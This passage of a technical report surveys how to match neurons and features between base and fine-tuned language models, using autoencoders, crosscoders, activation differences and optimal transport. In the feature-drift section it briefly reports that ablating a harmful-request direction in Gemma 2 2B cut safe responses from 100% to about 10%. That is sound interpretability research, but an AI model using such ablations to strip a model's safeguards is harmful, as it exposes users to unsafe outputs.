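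On ImageNet models, scores rose in the deeper layer of ResNet50 and in both tested layers of a vision transformer, but fell in ResNet50's intermediate layer. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have constructed new representations instead of recovering the original features. Separately trained autoencoders store their features in an arbitrary order, so this approach still requires matching them.

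None of these three extensions has been tested on a network before and after fine-tuning. Their experiments compared separately trained networks, simulated data or brain recordings. The suggestions below for fine-tuned networks are therefore based partly on the arithmetic above.

| Question | Is matching needed? | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Has the layer changed how it relates inputs to each other? | No | CKA or Procrustes distance |
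| Has this particular neuron changed? | Only by index | Distance or correlation with its earlier self |
| Have neurons exchanged roles? | Yes | Gap between identity and permutation distance, with the trace |
| Have neurons mixed their roles? | Yes, as a baseline | Gap between permutation and Procrustes distance |
| Which neurons have no earlier counterpart? | Yes, but not for every neuron | Partial soft matching |
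| Do layers of different widths contain similar neurons? | Yes | Soft matching distance |
| Do the same features survive in different mixtures? | Yes, between features | Matching of sparse autoencoder features |

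## Neuron identity in fine-tuned language models

Whether a language model's neurons need matching depends on which part of the network is compared. Most current language models are transformers, whose attention and feed-forward blocks alternately read from the residual stream and add to it. The feed-forward blocks have hidden neurons of the kind discussed so far, each with an activation function. The residual stream has coordinates but no such neurons, yet most comparisons between base and fine-tuned models use it.

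### What a transformer leaves free

A feed-forward block computes o = W₂ f(W₁h), where h is the stream vector. Reordering its hidden neurons works as in any other hidden layer and changes nothing outside the block. Many recent models add a "gate" matrix beside W₁, and its rows must be reordered in the same way as those of W₁.

The residual stream can also be rotated. Suppose an orthogonal matrix Q turns every stream vector h into Qh. If we replace each matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ, and each matrix W that writes to it with QW, every block receives the same values as before, because WQᵀQh = Wh. Adding a block's output o to the stream still works, because Q(h + o) = Qh + Qo.

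A common form of normalization divides h by its overall size, which rotation doesn't change, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The next weight matrix can absorb those gains. But a weight matrix generally can't absorb a gain applied to a block's output just before the addition, so models with such gains allow fewer rotations.

Matching two hidden neurons therefore pairs two nonlinear functions, but the stream coordinates being matched may be arbitrary mixtures. The trace can stay at 1 even when a rotation mixes the coordinates, as in the earlier 45-degree example.

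Fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder the residual stream, even though the stream has more symmetries than the feed-forward hidden layers. Skip connections restrict reordering as they do in ResNet-101, but in a language model the whole network would have to switch to the new coordinates together. Two hidden neurons in a feed-forward block can exchange roles through changes to their own weights alone. If neurons in language models do exchange roles, it is therefore more likely to happen in the feed-forward blocks.

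### Sparse autoencoders on chat models

A sparse autoencoder trained on a base model can test whether the chat version still uses the same residual stream coordinates. The autoencoder applies fixed weights to each coordinate, so if fine-tuning had shuffled or rotated the coordinates, the wrong features would activate and the reconstruction would be poor.

In *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also work on its chat version, using a middle layer of three model pairs. They replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder did almost as well as one trained on the chat model itself. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results. The layer was important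 for prediction, since setting its activations to zero raised the Mistral chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37.

The researchers left out activations of extreme size, fewer than 1% of the total and mostly at the start of a text, because the borrowed autoencoder reconstructed them badly. Training that autoencoder on another 5 million tokens fixed the problem, whereas training a new one took 800 million.

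The transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights were unusually far apart. The features may have changed, or the coordinates may simply no longer have lined up. Fitting a rotation between the two streams before applying the autoencoder would help distinguish these explanations.

Autoencoders trained on base models transferred better to chat models in Gemma 2. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a base autoencoder added 0.863 to the loss of the 2B base model and 0.886 to that of its chat version. For the 9B chat model, *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that base autoencoders raised the loss almost as little as autoencoders trained on chat activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relies on the same kind of transfer. It trains an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base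 model and applies it to post-trained versions.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The share of variance left unexplained by autoencoders trained on the base models rose by about 5% when the text changed from ordinary documents to chats. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%, so most of the increase came from the change in text.

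However, the two models did not always activate the same features. Galichin and colleagues compared the active features on the 13–17% of tokens where the models' activations differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9). The overlap, which is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either, was only 0.1 to 0.5. It was low partly because they chose tokens on which the activations differed. But the autoencoder's reconstruction was still closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, so the old features described the new activations.

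Feature drift means that a feature keeps its direction in the residual stream but becomes active on different inputs. In Gemma 2 2B, only 5 of the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests were the same in the base and chat models. Removing the direction built from the chat model's 64 features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the direction built from the base model's 64 features cut it only to about 70%.

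This kind of drift shows the difference between two easily confused notions of identity, one based on a feature's direction and the other on its activations. Matching features by direction would pair each one with itself, while matching them by activations might not.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models at once. Each feature has a single activation for a given input but a separate direction in each model's stream:

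reconstructed base activation = Σ_j f_j d_j^base + constant

reconstructed chat activation = Σ_j f_j d_j^chat + constant

If the chat model's coordinates were in a different order, the crosscoder could learn chat directions reordered in the same way and fit equally well. The crosscoder therefore does not need identity matching, so comparing d_j^base with d_j^chat coordinate by coordinate tests whether that matching holds.

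Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They defined a feature as shared if its directions in the two models had similar lengths, and 62,373 of the 73,728 features met this definition. For 61% of the shared features, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. The residual stream has 2,304 coordinates, so unrelated directions would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. A wholesale reordering of the coordinates during fine-tuning could not produce these results.

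The two sets of directions started from identical weights, so some of their similarity could be left over from the start of training, which weakens the evidence a little. But the trained crosscoder explained 87% of the variance in the chat model's activations, and it could hardly have done so with directions in the wrong coordinates. Starting the two sets from independent weights would be a cleaner test, particularly for the 39% of shared features whose similarity was below 0.9.

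Crosscoders also give a count of features that only the fine-tuned model has. That count depends heavily on the training loss. The original version penalises the lengths of the directions (an L1 penalty), which can shrink a feature's base direction to zero even though the base model uses the feature. It can also give one concept separate features in the two models. Minder and colleagues compared it with BatchTopK, which instead keeps only the strongest features in each batch:

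| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned-only features, BatchTopK | Fine-tuned-only features, L1 | Share of L1 features judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 134 | 3,176 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 97 | 2,442 | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 17 | 1,844 | 58% |
| Gemma 2 2B medical | 0 | 246 | 96% |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning | 0 | 59 | 98% |

Minder and colleagues identified features that had been falsely classified as new by measuring how well each one explained the base model's activations. The BatchTopK counts of new features may be too low. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that the standard joint loss favours shared features over exclusive ones, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active on different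 inputs, a distinction needed to identify feature drift.

Another of their experiments tests whether the two models' coordinates match, without using learned features. They fed the base model's activations into the chat model's later layers, but kept the chat model's own activations at the template tokens that mark the start and end of each turn. Over full responses, the hybrid's predictions differed from the chat model's by a KL divergence of 0.239 (zero would mean they were identical). The chat model's later layers could evidently use the base model's activations without translation.

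### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

The simplest comparison subtracts the base model's stream vector from the fine-tuned model's, coordinate by coordinate, which assumes identity matching. Let u be the real change, and suppose fine-tuning has also reordered the coordinates by Π. The difference is then

Π(h + u) − h = Πu + (Π − I)h.

The second term comes only from the reordering. If many coordinates had moved, this term would usually be much larger than u when u is small. A rotation would have the same effect.

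In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used this subtraction on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on narrow material such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through the original and fine-tuned versions of each model and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

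They then translated the average differences into words. Across the types of fine-tuning, 20–80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data. Adding a difference to the fine-tuned model's stream also made it write text resembling that data. A GPT-5 agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the differences did so in 39%.

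The readable words and the effect of adding the difference back both depend on the coordinates keeping their meanings through fine-tuning. Because the method succeeded on so many models, a broad reordering of the middle-layer residual stream is very unlikely, though a few swapped coordinates could go unnoticed.

Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data weakened the traces, even at one part unrelated text to ten parts training data. Minder, Slocum and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting on data about a single subject. Broad fine-tuning can therefore change a model a great deal without leaving a readable average difference, so failing to find one would have been harder to interpret than finding one.

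They also replaced the fine-tuned stream's component along the average difference with the base model's component. This improved predictions on unrelated text for two of the three models tested. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing the component along other directions was also disruptive, which the researchers attributed to a larger divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' representations. Plain subtraction is therefore less reliable for that pair.

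### The feed-forward neurons

This evidence can't show whether the feed-forward neurons changed order, because reordering them doesn't change the residual stream. An autoencoder or crosscoder trained on the stream would give exactly the same results even if every feed-forward neuron in a chat model had swapped places with another.

Weight distances also give reason to doubt large-scale exchanges. Minder, Dumas and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuned language models stay close to their base models in weight space, whereas an exchange requires each neuron to move the full distance to another neuron's weights. Kwok and colleagues found barriers in BERT and OLMo, but they compared sibling models, so the barriers don't show whether fine-tuning exchanges neurons.

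Some fine-tuning methods limit how many neurons can exchange positions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and learns a low-rank matrix that is added to it. Swapping rows w_i and w_j of W means adding (e_i − e_j)(w_j − w_i)ᵀ, where e_i is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has rank one, and separate swaps generally need one rank each. A rank-8 update can therefore swap at most about 8 pairs exactly, or 16 of the 14,336 neurons in a feed-forward block of Mistral-7B. Activation matching could still assign more than 16 neurons to different positions by confusing near-duplicates.

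*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test for whether two models share an origin. Its statistic was below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every related pair and spread evenly between 0 and 1 for independent ones. The test still linked Vicuna-7B to its base model, Llama 2 7B, after the researchers retrained all 32 of Vicuna's feed-forward blocks. However, a shared origin doesn't establish whether individual neurons have kept their positions.

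No study found so far measures a transport trace between a base language model and its fine-tuned version. The calculation looks feasible, since the cost matrix for one feed-forward block of Mistral-7B would have about 206 million entries and take up less than a gigabyte. The calculation should use activations from after the activation function, where single neurons are distinct. It should also include both ordinary text and chats, because the results on feature drift show that the choice of text matters.

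### Which weights matter after fine-tuning

Other researchers study which parts of a model a task depends on and how this dependence changes during fine-tuning. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) try to predict before fine-tuning which parts will be important, so that they can train only those. They use "neuron" to mean a single number in a weight matrix, which this report calls a weight. By their definition, Mistral-7B has about 7 billion neurons.

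The starting point is an existing method that estimates importance from two inputs, one normal and one altered:

importance ≈ (activation on the normal input − activation on the altered input) × gradient of the output score.

Chen, Zhu and Wang first fine-tune briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate. They extrapolate along that small change in the weights to estimate the importance scores after full fine-tuning. Because nobody knows in advance how far full fine-tuning will move the weights, they average over ten distances.

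On arithmetic problems of two to five digits, they updated only 20% of Mistral-7B's weights. Choosing these weights by their importance before fine-tuning gave 55.8% accuracy, against 43.8% for a random choice. Choosing them by scores from the briefly fine-tuned model gave 87.2%, and using the extrapolated scores gave 98.8%. Training all the weights gave only 15.7%, so the training settings probably suited partial updates better. Still, the gap between 55.8% and 98.8% suggests that importance before fine-tuning is a poor guide to importance afterwards.

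Neurons can change in importance without exchanging roles. For example, two neurons with different roles might each change by 1 between the normal and altered inputs and have outgoing weights of 2 and 0.1, so their importance scores are also 2 and 0.1. If fine-tuning exchanges only the outgoing weights, the scores swap, but both neurons respond to inputs as before and the trace is 1. If the neurons exchange places completely, the scores also swap, but the trace is 0. Two equally important neurons could exchange roles without changing the scores.

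### Matching separately trained language models

Separately trained language models have no shared neuron numbering, so comparing them requires matching. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) learns an affine map, a matrix plus a constant, from one model's residual stream to another's, and uses it to transfer sparse autoencoder weights between models of different sizes. Autoencoders usually transfer from a base model to its chat version without such a map.

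Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, use optimal transport to merge a large language model into a smaller one with a different architecture. The cost of matching two activation channels is 1 minus their correlation. A second transport plan matches the layers, much as in the multi-level method described earlier. If Q_in and Q_out are the plans for a weight matrix's inputs and outputs, the large model's matrix W becomes

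Q_out W Q_inᵀ.

If the transport plans are permutations, this is the ordinary rule for reordering a layer. Cui and colleagues then replace only the most active neurons in the smaller model and train it further. They report consistent gains over the original small models in languages with little training data, including Cantonese, Malaysian and Thai.

Transport plans are less suited to the residual stream. A plan can blend stream coordinates, but it cannot reproduce most rotations of them, because a rotation matrix usually has negative entries and a plan cannot.

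One-to-one matching of feed-forward neurons also has a limit, which worsens as models grow. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared separately trained models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen 2.5 families, with up to 30 billion parameters. The researchers ran about 10 million tokens through each pair of models and counted two neurons as a match only if each was the other's most correlated partner across all layers. Untrained models had few matches.

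The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about 10 times as many matches, so the share of neurons matched would be about a fifth as large. Dravid and colleagues attribute this to superposition, with neurons dominated by one feature recurring across models while the others mix features in ways specific to each model. A transport plan that has to match every neuron would therefore make more poor matches as models grow.

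Fine-tuned models should be easier to match because they inherit the base model's particular mixtures as well as its cleaner neurons. Applying the same mutual-match test to a base model and its chat version would show how many of the reliably matched neurons kept their index, without forcing the rest into pairs.
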